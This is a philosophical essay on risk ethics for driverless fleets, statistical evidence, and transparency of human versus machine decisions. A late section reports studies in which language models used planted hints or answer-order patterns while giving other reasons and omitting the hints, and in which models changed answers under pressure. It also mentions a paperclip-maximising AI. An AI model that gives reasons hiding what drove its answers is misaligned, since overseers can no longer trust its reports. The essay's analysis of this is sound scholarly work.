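A surgeon may not kill one patient to give his organs to five others, but the operator's case is different. Even if the operator kills the 16 and merely fails to save the 96, and killing is worse than letting die, nobody benefits from the deaths of the 16, whereas the surgeon uses his patient's death to save the five. The surgeon also puts his patient in more danger, while the 16 were safer with the fleet than without it. The distinction between killing and letting die hardly helps a regulator, who licenses both human drivers and machines and must choose which of them will put the residents at risk.

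### Complaints before and after

Contractualists care especially that the 16 were safer with the fleet. Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon developed in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is right only if it is justifiable to each person it affects. Contractualists try to make the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible. They do not add complaints together, so they would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

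This is clear enough when everyone knows who will be harmed, but contractualists disagree about risk. An ex ante complaint is based on the risk a person faced beforehand, so a small chance of death gives someone only a weak complaint. An ex post complaint is based on the harm the person in fact suffered. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends the ex ante version with an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and there are three possible vaccines:

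| Vaccine | What happens | Strongest complaint ex ante | Strongest complaint ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one paralysed leg | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 children, already identified, die and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

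An ex post contractualist has to prefer vaccine 1 to vaccine 2, because about 1,000 children will almost certainly die with vaccine 2. Frick prefers vaccine 2. He asks what one would choose for a single child, thinking only of her interests. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates the answer by valuing a healthy life at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0. Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her, and vaccine 2 is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. The same is true for every other child, so vaccine 2 is justifiable to each of them, including those who later die. Vaccine 3 is not justifiable to everyone, because 1,000 particular children have no chance of benefiting from it.

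If everyone runs the same risk, the fleet in the invented city is like vaccine 2. It cuts each resident's yearly chance of dying on the road by four fifths, and no resident could have wanted the higher risk for her own sake. The operator can truthfully tell the families of all 20 victims that the fleet was in the victims' interest when the city accepted it. (It may also owe them an account of what happened, which is a separate duty.)

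The ex post version also permits the fleet, even though it rules out vaccine 2. It rules out the vaccine because death is a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg, however many legs are at stake. In the fleet's case, lives are at stake on both sides. One of the 16 can complain of losing a life that human drivers would have spared, and one of the 96 could make an equally strong complaint if the city refused the fleet. Scanlon holds that when the strongest complaints on each side are equal, the side with more people should prevail. Philosophers dispute his argument for this, but Rüger finds the conclusion highly plausible. The two versions would give different verdicts if the fleet's main benefit were convenience, because an ex post contractualist could not let cheaper taxi rides outweigh a death, however many people took them.

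Rüger's objection to Frick is that ex ante complaints depend on what people happen to know. In his example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him shoot either at one box made of ordinary glass, which kills the person inside, or at the 25 others, whose heavy glass stops the bullets but splinters and permanently disfigures the people inside. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will tell you to spare her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. If life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5, each hostage's prospects are:

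villain shoots at the one box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

villain shoots at the 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

Every hostage should therefore want him to shoot at the one box, and Frick's view implies that you should let him. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should make it right to let someone die to protect others from a much smaller harm. He thinks contractualism was meant to avoid adding up harms in this way.

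This objection matters for unexplained failures. Suppose the fleet's five unexplained deaths come from a flaw that makes the software miss people who walk in some unusual way. While nobody knows this, everyone's risk appears to fall, and the fleet seems justifiable to each resident. Once the operator finds out, the people who walk that way have a much stronger complaint. On a crude ex ante view, the operator could protect its justification by not looking for the flaw. Frick offers a partial answer. He thinks it is permissible to give a vaccine without an expensive test to find out whom it will fail, but only if the test would exceed "justifiable limits" on what people can be expected to spend on finding out. So an operator could appeal to its own ignorance if its engineers had looked hard and found nothing, but not if it had skipped an affordable test.

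### When someone's own risk rises

So far everyone in the city has run the same risk, but in real cities people's risks differ a great deal. Residents who seldom travel by car gain little from safer journeys, and most of the danger they face on the road comes from other people's vehicles. A fleet could increase that danger by using quiet back streets as short cuts or by being bad at detecting wheelchairs. Early passenger airbags in American cars similarly saved many adults but made the front seat more dangerous for children.

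Suppose the fleet still cuts the city's deaths from 100 to 20, but deaths in one group rise from two a year to five. How strong each member's complaint is depends on the size of the group:

| | Group of 100,000 | Group of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in each member's yearly risk | 3 in 100,000 | 30 in 100,000 |
| Fall in everyone else's yearly risk | 9.2 in 100,000 | 8.4 in 100,000 |
| Strongest ex ante complaint | Against refusing the fleet | Against accepting it |

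The totals are the same in both columns. But each member of the smaller group loses more than any other resident gains, so an ex ante contractualist has to side with that group and forgo saving 80 lives a year.

Frick accepts a similar result in another of his cases. A miner, Jones, will die unless a company pays for a costly rescue, but the same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two of them on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because a claim to be saved from certain death is stronger than a claim to a small reduction in risk. If there were 1,000 other miners, and 20 of them would be saved on average, he admits that his theory goes too far and lets the loss of life override it. Rüger replies that if Frick can appeal to the total number of deaths when his theory gives the wrong answer, so can an ex post contractualist, which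 makes it hard to see what contractualism contributes. Rüger has a point about the theory, but Frick's compromise may still be right. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds a similar tension in public health between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He concludes that ex ante contractualism identifies considerations that any ethics of risk needs, even if it isn't a complete ethics of risk.

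Frick's own defence of vaccine 2 also doesn't cover a case like this. It works by breaking a large gamble into identical small ones, one for each child. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, points out that the routine activities he discusses can't be broken up this way because their risks are not the same for everyone, and traffic is surely one of those activities.

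In practice the city would rarely have to choose between saving the 80 lives and protecting the group. It could keep the fleet off certain streets or require the operator to fix its detection of wheelchairs before expanding. The group's complaint is strongest when such a remedy is cheap and the operator hasn't adopted it, because the operator then can't claim that the extra risk was necessary to save the others.

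Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that pedestrians benefit too. But that rate is an average, and it could hide a small group whose risk has gone up. Krügel and Uhl (2022) argue in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* that these cars also distribute risk among road users in ordinary traffic, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, a car that leaves a cyclist more room may have to drive closer to oncoming traffic. Human drivers make this trade-off differently every time, but a company makes it for a whole fleet, so if its cars pass cyclists too closely, cyclists wherever the fleet drives bear the extra risk.

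### Numbers in court

People are also uneasy about relying on numbers in court. At about 1 a.m. on 6 January 1941, a bus forced Betty Smith off the road in Winthrop, Massachusetts, and she hit a parked car. She couldn't identify the bus, according to *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001). She sued the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street, and lost, because the court thought she had shown only that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her. In the philosophers' version, the bus is blue and one company owns most of the blue buses in town.

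*Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) uses taxis instead. A cab injures Mrs Smith, and six of the ten cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. A civil court needs only to find that Red Cab was more likely than not responsible, and the probability is 60%, yet most people feel that Red Cab should not have to pay. In the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher case (1977), a thousand people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. The organisers could sue any spectator and show a 50.1% probability that he got in without paying. They could therefore sue all thousand and win every time, although 499 had paid.

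Raising the probability doesn't remove the unease. In another of Thomson's cases, two men who both want a third man dead fire at him independently. One, Tice, fires 95 pellets and the other fires five, and a single pellet kills the victim. The chance that it was Tice's is 95%, but Thomson would still be uncomfortable about convicting him of murder. She thinks the evidence lacks a causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. If the cab was red, that would explain why a witness says it looked red, but Red Cab's market share has no such connection with the accident. A jury that relied on market share might reach the right verdict, but only by luck, and Thomson has considerable sympathy with the view that it is unjust to hold someone liable that way.

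Thomson's objection to blaming a company on numbers alone does not show that it is wrong to accept a fleet on numbers alone, because she does not object to statistics as such. She describes a firm whose workforce has a very different racial mix from the local population. These figures can be proper evidence that the firm turned an applicant away because of race, since an intention to discriminate would explain both the figures and the rejection. A fleet's crash record is likewise causally connected to how safe the software is, because the way the software drives helps to produce the record.

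Mistakes also have different consequences. Thomson says criminal trials require a high standard of proof because society considers it much worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. For a regulator, refusing a safe fleet and accepting a dangerous one both lead to deaths. The residents of the invented city also each get a lower risk of dying, whereas the spectators who bought tickets gain nothing from being sued.

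The reluctance does carry over to judgements about a particular crash. Suppose the log of one of the fleet's fatal crashes is lost. The operator points out that a careful driver could not have avoided 15 of the 20 crashes, and concludes that this one was 75% likely to have been unavoidable. The figure is correct, but it comes from other crashes. A court that cleared the operator on this basis would have to clear it every time a log went missing, and the operator would have less reason to keep its logs safe. The fleet's low total is a good reason to have the fleet, but it is no better as a defence, because it does not establish what the car did to this victim.

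Sometimes, though, statistics may be the only evidence available. Sridharan (2025), in *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts*, compares the blue bus case with that of a company that has illegally released fumes known to cause a rare disease for over twenty years. If the disease also has other causes, it may be impossible to prove that the fumes made a particular patient ill, and a court that required such proof could leave every patient without compensation. Victims of a fleet's unexplained failures might be in a similar position, since fleet-wide figures could show that a flaw exists even though no single log shows whom it harmed.

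### Saving the right lives

In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Antti Kauppinen thinks that adding up deaths leaves out who created the danger. Kauppinen imagines three students racing home from a party who jump over a wall into the path of a truck. The driver can't stop, and can avoid them only by steering at Sven, who is walking along the footpath. Kauppinen thinks she should not, although three people may die instead of one, because the students chose to do something they could have known was dangerous and it would be unfair to make Sven bear the harm. In a second case, a misleading sign has sent three marathon runners onto an open road. They could not have known about the danger, so Kauppinen thinks they have as much right to protection as the man on the footpath, and the driver should steer towards him to save the greater number.

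Kauppinen calls the students liable to harm, meaning they lack a right not to suffer this harm. He does not mean that they deserve it. To treat the two cases differently, a driver has to recognise that the students are reckless and the runners are lost. Kauppinen thinks people are fairly good at this and that automated cars in the near future will not be. So although automation would save lives, he writes, "it would not necessarily save the right lives".

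He suggests two alternatives to keeping the cars off the road. Society might accept the injustice if such cases are rare enough and the benefits large enough. Or human drivers could take over where collisions with people are likely, which he expects would lead to more accidents but save some innocent people.

The figures from the invented city count against the second compromise. Even if all 20 of the fleet's victims were innocent, human drivers would kill more innocent people than the fleet unless at least 80 of the drivers' 100 victims had brought the danger on themselves. That is hard to believe when the dead include passengers, pedestrians and people in other cars. Waymo's results with pedestrians also suggest that handing control to a human driver on a crowded street would usually put everyone there in more danger. Kauppinen's truck driver understands at once what the students are doing,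 but a real driver with a second to react may notice only that there are people in the road.

In Kauppinen's example, Jerry looks after his self-driving car well, but it goes out of control through no fault of his. It can either hit Janey, who is sunbathing in a park, or crash into a ravine with Jerry inside. Kauppinen thinks the car should go into the ravine by default, because Jerry chose an activity he knew could endanger others and Janey did not. Since Jerry's responsibility is slight, the choice could instead be made by lottery, with perhaps a four in five chance of endangering Jerry and a one in five chance of endangering Janey. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin had argued that such a user is merely unlucky, since he has done nothing that other users don't do. Kauppinen replies that Jerry's bad luck may mean he isn't to blame, but it doesn't make it fair for Janey to bear the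 harm from his choice.

This argument is persuasive when the user owns the car, but less so when she is a robotaxi passenger. Kauppinen compares users to managers, who share responsibility for what their staff do, but a passenger doesn't manage the taxi. If she would otherwise have driven herself, she has also made Janey safer by taking it. The company more plausibly chose to impose the risk, but it isn't in the car, so it can't be the one sent into the ravine. It can bear the burden only in other ways, such as by paying for the harm.

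### Being harmed by a machine's decision

All these arguments treat a death as equally bad whether a person or a machine causes it. The philosopher Linda Eggert questions this. She argues that letting a machine decide whether to harm someone, and whom, may be a distinct wrong, even if the machine does less harm than a person would. A responsible person can see that a choice is a moral one, can reason about it, and cares about getting it right. Current AI systems can do none of this in the sense she means, even if they follow rules that a moral person would endorse. Eggert thinks we owe it to one another to give such decisions only to those who can want to do the right thing. She compares this with our refusal to appoint psychopaths as judges.

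Eggert also rejects the idea that being run over by a driverless car is just bad luck, like being struck by lightning, because the victim had a right not to be harmed. But on the usual view, violating a right means breaching a duty, and a machine has no duties. One answer is that the duty belonged to the people who designed the car or put it on the road. Eggert worries that this may not cover systems that act very independently of their makers.

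Her argument applies best when a system chooses between people. A car that fails to detect a child has not decided that the child may be hurt. Most of the fleet's fatal crashes would probably be failures of this kind or collisions it could not avoid. Human drivers seldom make a moral decision in a crash either, and those who are drunk or asleep are in no state to make one. Eggert would say that the failings of some people don't justify handing moral decisions to machines. That reply is fair for judges, whom a state can select with care, but a city has to let nearly everyone with a licence drive on its roads.

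Even if being killed by a machine is a further wrong, the fleet in the invented city would come out worse only if each of the 20 deaths it causes counted for more than five deaths caused by human drivers. Eggert does not claim that the wrong is nearly that serious. She describes the lack of moral understanding as one reason against delegating a decision, to be weighed against others, and she allows that its weight varies from a great deal in sentencing criminals to none in sorting recycling.

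Deciding which patients a hospital treats first resembles sentencing more than driving does, because helping one patient sooner means making another wait. A patient could reasonably want that decision made by someone who understands what it means for her. But if software made fewer fatal mistakes with patients like her, having a person decide would raise her chance of dying.

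## Whether human decisions are as opaque as machine decisions

A patient who wants a person to decide how soon a hospital treats her may also want to ask that person for reasons. A nurse can tell her why she has to wait. Many AI systems can't, and others produce explanations that may have little to do with how they reached the decision. Critics therefore often demand more transparency from machines than from people in the same job. This double standard is separate from the one about safety, since a system can be very safe and very hard to understand. Whether the demand is fair depends partly on how well the nurse's answer explains the decision.

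### The argument for a single standard

In 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, said that nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it could fully explain its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that human decision-makers could not meet this standard either. In steps, their argument is:

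1. Opaque AI systems are, or could easily be, at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. People accept human decision-makers who are no more transparent than that.
3. How much transparency a decision needs depends on what is at stake, whoever or whatever makes it.
4. So it is a mistake to demand more transparency from AI than from people.

Zerilli and colleagues think people should have a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they object to demands to see a system's inner workings when a judge only has to state her reasons. A judge can say how much weight she gave to a defendant's record, but she can't say how her brain arrived at that weight. Appeals do little to make up for this, because higher courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable.

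Zerilli and colleagues also consider whether machines should meet a higher standard than people because one algorithm may decide for millions of people. They reply that a supreme court also decides for millions, and that both should meet a high standard because the stakes are high. Another objection is that nobody can punish or shame an algorithm. They answer that penalties exist to counter bad motives, which machines don't have. That answer is incomplete, because the companies that build and run the machines may well have such motives.

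### How well people know their own reasons

The claim that AI is at least as transparent as people relies on evidence that people often misstate why they acted. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In their best-known experiment, people taking a consumer survey chose among four identical pairs of stockings and then explained their choice. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they cited differences that did not exist.

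*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) cites Smith and Miller's 1978 objection that an effect across a group does not show what influenced any one person. Suppose 100 people chose among identical pairs of stockings, and 40 took the rightmost pair, 25 of whom would have taken it anyway. Position then made the difference for the other 15, but nobody can tell which 15. Any one of the 40 who denied that position had affected her choice would probably be right, but she would be mistaken if she said that her pair had a finer knit.

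Experiments on choice blindness avoid Smith and Miller's objection because the researchers know what each person chose. Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire to reverse people's answers on moral questions. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued for the opposite of what they had just said.

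In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers and then explain their choice. Wu sometimes swapped in the rejected answer before they explained, and they missed 91% of 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer linking Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet.

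The rates vary widely. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, people corrected 61% of 161 altered questionnaire answers, although most of them thought they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. People also do better when their options really differ. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* compared the weights people said they gave each feature of the options with the weights that best fitted their choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified the method they had used to choose, two to three times the rate expected by chance.

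A judge's task is more like choosing between different options than between identical stockings. The evidence therefore shows that people can be sincerely wrong about their reasons, but not that their reasons are usually worthless. It also covers only people, so establishing that AI is at least as transparent would require comparing human and machine explanations of the same kind of decision. Peters, a critic of the argument, reviewed the question in 2022 and knew of no study that had compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions.

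### An illusion of understanding

People may still overrate how well they understand human decisions. *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable* (Young, 2022) describes experiments in which Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) tested this. Participants read about a person or an algorithm judging whether a defendant would reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed disease, or which candidate to hire from a video interview. They rated their understanding of the process higher when a person made the decision.

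Bonezzi's team asked another group to explain how the person or algorithm would decide, and then to rate how well they understood the process. Trying to explain something tends to show people how little they know about it. Ratings fell for both, but they fell further for the human, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared. The team concluded that people have a stronger illusion of understanding human decisions than algorithmic ones.

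Further experiments suggested that people understand experts partly by imagining what they would do in the expert's place. Telling participants that a non-expert could easily judge a defendant's risk raised their ratings for the human expert but not for the algorithm. Asking participants to think about how they differed from a radiologist lowered their ratings for the radiologist, but asking the same about an algorithm had no such effect.

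These results undermine one reason for trusting people more than algorithms, which is the feeling that we know how people think. They don't show that people and algorithms are equally hard to understand. The ratings measure how well participants thought they understood, and in some cases a difference remained after they had tried to explain. Projecting our own thinking onto a radiologist may be a poor way to understand one, but it probably works better than doing the same with a neural network.

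### Explaining by beliefs and aims

Zerilli and colleagues base their case partly on people's ignorance of themselves, but they also think the reasons people give are usually the right kind of explanation, even though they leave out what happens in the brain. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining what something does. The physical stance uses physics and chemistry. The design stance uses how the parts work together, as when a mechanic explains an engine. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent and explains its behaviour by its beliefs and aims.

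Their example is Mary, who stays home on Saturday night. The useful explanation is that she spent too much last week and is saving to buy a home. A complete account of what her neurons did would not help a friend who wanted to know why she hadn't come out. People asking for reasons usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and they want only the factors that mattered most.

Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms can give explanations of roughly this kind. A car insurer might use its system to tell a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. The customer can understand this, check it against her habits and act on it, but she couldn't do any of that with a list of the network's internal settings.

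The same approach can explain some crashes. If a car brakes hard because its software has classified a plastic bag as a child, saying that it "believed" a child was in the road tells the passenger most of what she wants to know. In later work that Peters quotes, Zerilli adds that, to be good enough, such explanations should predict a system's decisions at least as well as people's explanations predict human decisions. This test makes the argument easier to check, but it also makes the argument fail for any system whose explanations do worse.

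### When the design matters

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that explanations by beliefs and aims are not always enough. They specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people:

- A system malfunctions because of a technical detail. People then need an explanation of its design, because an explanation by beliefs and aims leaves that detail out.
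- A system is a "proper" black box, meaning that nobody has access to its reasons in terms of beliefs and aims, even when it is working correctly. Only an explanation of its design is then available.

Their example of a malfunction is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. Software for controlling the plane's angle relied heavily on a single sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the software pushed the nose down. Saying that the system falsely believed the plane was climbing and decided to correct it is accurate but incomplete, because many different designs could have produced the same "belief". To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that one faulty sensor could bring the plane down.

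A defender of a single standard could answer that people's malfunctions also call for a deeper explanation. After a crash, investigators ask whether the pilot was ill or exhausted as well as what the pilot was trying to do. Günther and Kasirzadeh anticipate this objection and give the example of someone whose neurological disorder makes them swear at strangers. The disorder explains the swearing better than any supposed wish to insult people. But they point out that scientists often can't trace a person's behaviour to the wiring of the brain, whereas engineers can often trace an algorithm's behaviour to its design. Engineers can also change the design, which makes them more responsible for what the algorithm does than anyone is for another person's brain.

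The defender can accept all of this and still claim to apply a single standard. The rule would be to explain every decision as deeply as is reasonably practical, and it would require more of machines only because their decisions can be explained more deeply. Whether this counts as a double standard is mostly a matter of definition. In practice, Günther and Kasirzadeh are right that an investigator should seek more information about a machine's failure than a statement of reasons can provide.

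Zerilli and colleagues wrote that they knew of nobody who had argued that algorithms had more potential for transparency than people. That potential is now much clearer. An auditor can give a model the same case a thousand times, changing only the defendant's ethnicity, and see whether the decision changes. This test wouldn't work on a judge, who would remember the first hearing. Researchers can also change a model's internal state. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, Anthropic researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas and replaced it with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". This was good evidence that the model had used Texas as an intermediate step in reaching its original answer.

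Such work takes a great deal of effort for each question. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) introduced a tool that requires less effort and turns a model's internal numbers into English. One copy of the model describes the numbers, another tries to reconstruct them from the description, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld object that a description can be good enough to identify the numbers and still be wrong about what they do. For example, it might correctly link them to words like "sorry" but wrongly add that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Bazzani and Mossing have since reduced the number of false claims in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), although they found that long training could make the tool worse at some audits. Models are therefore easier to examine than people, but a readable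 description of a model's internals still needs checking, much as a person's reasons do.

The argument about black boxes is weaker. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that detects dogs in pictures from the colours of 1,200 pixels. One decisive factor might be:

x₁⁷ × (1 / x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Each x is the colour value of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs, such as that they have four legs. Software can produce a simpler approximation, but nobody can be sure it matches what the network computes.

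A defender could reply that people are black boxes in this sense too, since someone who recognises a friend can't say what combination of measurements her brain used. And if nobody can interpret the network's formula, explaining its design doesn't help an injured person. The remaining difference is how reliably we can predict behaviour by attributing beliefs. "She thinks that's her friend" predicts fairly well what a person will do next, but "the network thinks that's a panda" predicts a network's behaviour less reliably, as the gibbon label showed.

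Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, defend opaque systems differently, arguing that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on knowing how an algorithm decided than on understanding why its decision is correct. This works well for a refused loan but doesn't help with a fatal error, because nobody can show that an error was correct. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe proper consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an automated system sometimes violates this duty. They count such violations as a strong reason against opaque systems. Someone who favours a single standard for people and machines could reply that a judge who relies on a hunch about a defendant's face violates the same duty.

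Neither of Günther and Kasirzadeh's arguments shows that a city should refuse a safer fleet because some of its failures are unexplained. Günther and Kasirzadeh ask for as much transparency as is feasible at a reasonable cost. If an operator's engineers have searched thoroughly for the cause of five deaths and found nothing, the operator may already have provided that much.

### Reasons that bind

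Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that the evidence on self-knowledge misses part of what people do when they give reasons. They describe their past thinking, perhaps inaccurately, but they also commit themselves to acting on those reasons in future. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with even less, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. She knows this, so she has a motive to make experience count from now on, even if it played no part in the original decision. Philosophers call this self-regulation mindshaping.

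Peters finds support in the choice blindness experiments, where people's preferences tended to shift to fit the false explanations they had given, making those explanations truer. When researchers asked people to choose between the same faces again, those they had tricked tended to choose the face they had given reasons for instead of the one they had first picked. In a 2018 study of political opinions by Strandberg and colleagues, people who had unknowingly endorsed the opposite of their own view still leaned towards that opposite view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

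A machine's explanation often comes from a second program that looks for patterns in the first one's decisions and has no influence on them. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that wrongly says it uses age. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation predicts many decisions correctly. It stays wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a judge who wrongly cited age would be under pressure to start basing decisions on it.

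Peters adds that trained intuition can be opaque and still have a rational source. A doctor may no longer remember why a combination of symptoms worries her, but she learned to worry about it from teachers who could give reasons. He concedes that people absorb prejudices in the same way, that weakness of will can keep them from acting on their commitments, and that AI may still be more accurate or even more transparent overall. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), he stresses the similarities between human and AI opacity and argues that scientists don't need full transparency to trust each other's use of AI.

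The argument works best where other people see many of a person's decisions. Because people are rarely accused of inconsistency, Peters infers that they usually live up to the reasons they give. But most rejected applicants never learn who the recruiter hired, so she could be inconsistent for years without anyone noticing. A judge who cites age could also go on using ethnicity in the many cases where both would lead to the same decision.

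A defender of a single standard can also answer that the company operating the system can make the commitment. If it explains a crash and then changes the software, it has bound itself in much the same way as the recruiter. Peters leaves room for this answer because he compares a single person with a single system and sets aside combinations of the two. The answer doesn't work when nobody can find the cause of a failure, because the company then has no reason it can promise to act on. A family also can't learn why someone died from a commitment about the future, whether a person or a company makes it.

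### Reasons written by language models

Peters wrote before chatbots came into wide use. When a language model explains itself, the explanation becomes part of the text from which it produces its next words, so the reasons it gives can affect what it does. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers had models make a choice and left it in the conversation. The models' later preferences followed that choice in about 99% of cases. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that a model tended to stick to its earlier answer when that answer was visible, but not when researchers said it came from another model.

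This kind of commitment is fragile. Wu told fifteen language models, without pressuring them, that they had preferred an answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the mistake. But when Wu removed the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation and left only their choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted 51.7% of the false statements, up from 1.5%. When Wu stated their choice correctly but pressed them to change it, the typical model changed it 91% of the time. By contrast, the people in Strandberg's study kept their new opinions for a week without a transcript.

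Developers might be able to build in stronger commitments. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, proposes changing the factors that a model has called decisive and checking whether its answer changes accordingly. Developers could then reward the model for passing this test. This would directly answer Peters, since the explanation would help to shape later decisions.

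At present, a model's stated reasoning often omits what drives its answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which researchers showed models multiple-choice examples where the correct answer always came first. The models began to favour the first option in new questions but generally gave other reasons for choosing it. People did much the same in the stockings study. In other studies, models used hints that researchers had planted about the answer but usually did not mention them in their reasoning. When researchers cut the reasoning short or inserted errors into it, the answer often stayed the same, so the model had not depended on those steps.

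*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites findings that stated reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, as when it can't solve a long problem without written steps. Researchers have also trained models to reason more faithfully, but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that an improvement on one measure of faithfulness may not carry over to others.

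Models have some access to their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether its reports about itself changed. The results showed limited self-awareness, though even the best models detected an inserted concept only about 20% of the time.

This evidence gives mixed support to the claim that AI is at least as transparent as people. Language models and people both give fluent reasons that omit real influences, so neither's reasons should be taken on trust. But in controlled studies, people were fairly accurate in reporting how they weighed their options, and the models' failure to mention hints they had used gives little reason to expect similar accuracy from them.

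### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this makes an equal standard appropriate. The second premise in his version of the double standard argument is that if opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill thinks this premise overlooks what the opacity may hide.

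Hill argues that human opacity is stable, uniform and safe. The hidden processes behind people's decisions evolved slowly in similar environments and are much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals. Hill's extreme example is an AI that finds some strange way of following its instructions and decides to turn the universe into paper clips. No human decision-maker would do that, however little anyone understands the brain. His more ordinary example is discrimination. People will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI might discriminate in new ways and hide it better. A system that gives plausible, human-sounding reasons could make such dangers harder to notice.

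Hill says this is not a double standard, because he would apply the same test to people. He would not entrust decisions to new kinds of humans who changed as fast as AI and might be just as indifferent to others. If there were only one kind of opaque AI, and people had watched it for a long time and found it as predictable as humans, there might be no relevant difference.

Zerilli and colleagues could reply that they already allow for danger, since they want stricter standards where the stakes are higher. But Hill's point is also about how well people know the ways a system fails. Two systems could make the same decision with the same stakes, and people might have a good idea of how one goes wrong but very little idea of how the other does. To answer Hill, a defender would have to say that standards also depend on how familiar a decision-maker's errors are, or show that AI's errors are familiar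 enough.

Human opacity is also less safe than Hill suggests. In the hypothetical city, human drivers kill 100 people a year, and many of those drivers could not say why they looked away from the road. People do have the advantage of knowing from long experience roughly how often and in what ways drivers fail. But they learned this by watching drivers, and they can also learn how machines fail by watching them.

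How far Hill's argument applies therefore depends on the system. A driving system can only drive, and every car in a fleet can run the same version of its software. Such a system could come close to meeting Hill's conditions if its operator left that version unchanged for long enough, but operators keep updating their software. General-purpose language models are much further from the conditions, because developers replace them often and people use them for tasks that nobody has tested.

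Even where the conditions are not met, Hill is too quick to treat transparency as the remedy for danger. Someone worried about an unfamiliar system could instead ask for longer trials, limits on what it may do, or a person able to stop it. Transparency is the better remedy if an explanation would reveal a danger that trials would miss, but a poor one if the system would give the same plausible explanation whether or not it was dangerous.

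## What a good record leaves unknown when failures are unexplained

The argument for acceptance holds only if a system that has caused less harm than people continues to do so. A record covers only the past, so relying on it means assuming that the future will be similar enough. Knowing why a system fails might help to check that assumption, especially if AI fails in unfamiliar ways, as Hill fears. But medicine has often done without such knowledge.

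### Medicines nobody understood

In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, compares medical AI to drugs that work in ways doctors don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and nobody is sure why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. Doctors had good reason to use both, because patients who took them did better. London thinks regulators should likewise demand rigorous tests of a medical AI system's accuracy on a particular task, and should not prefer a less accurate system just because it is easier to understand.

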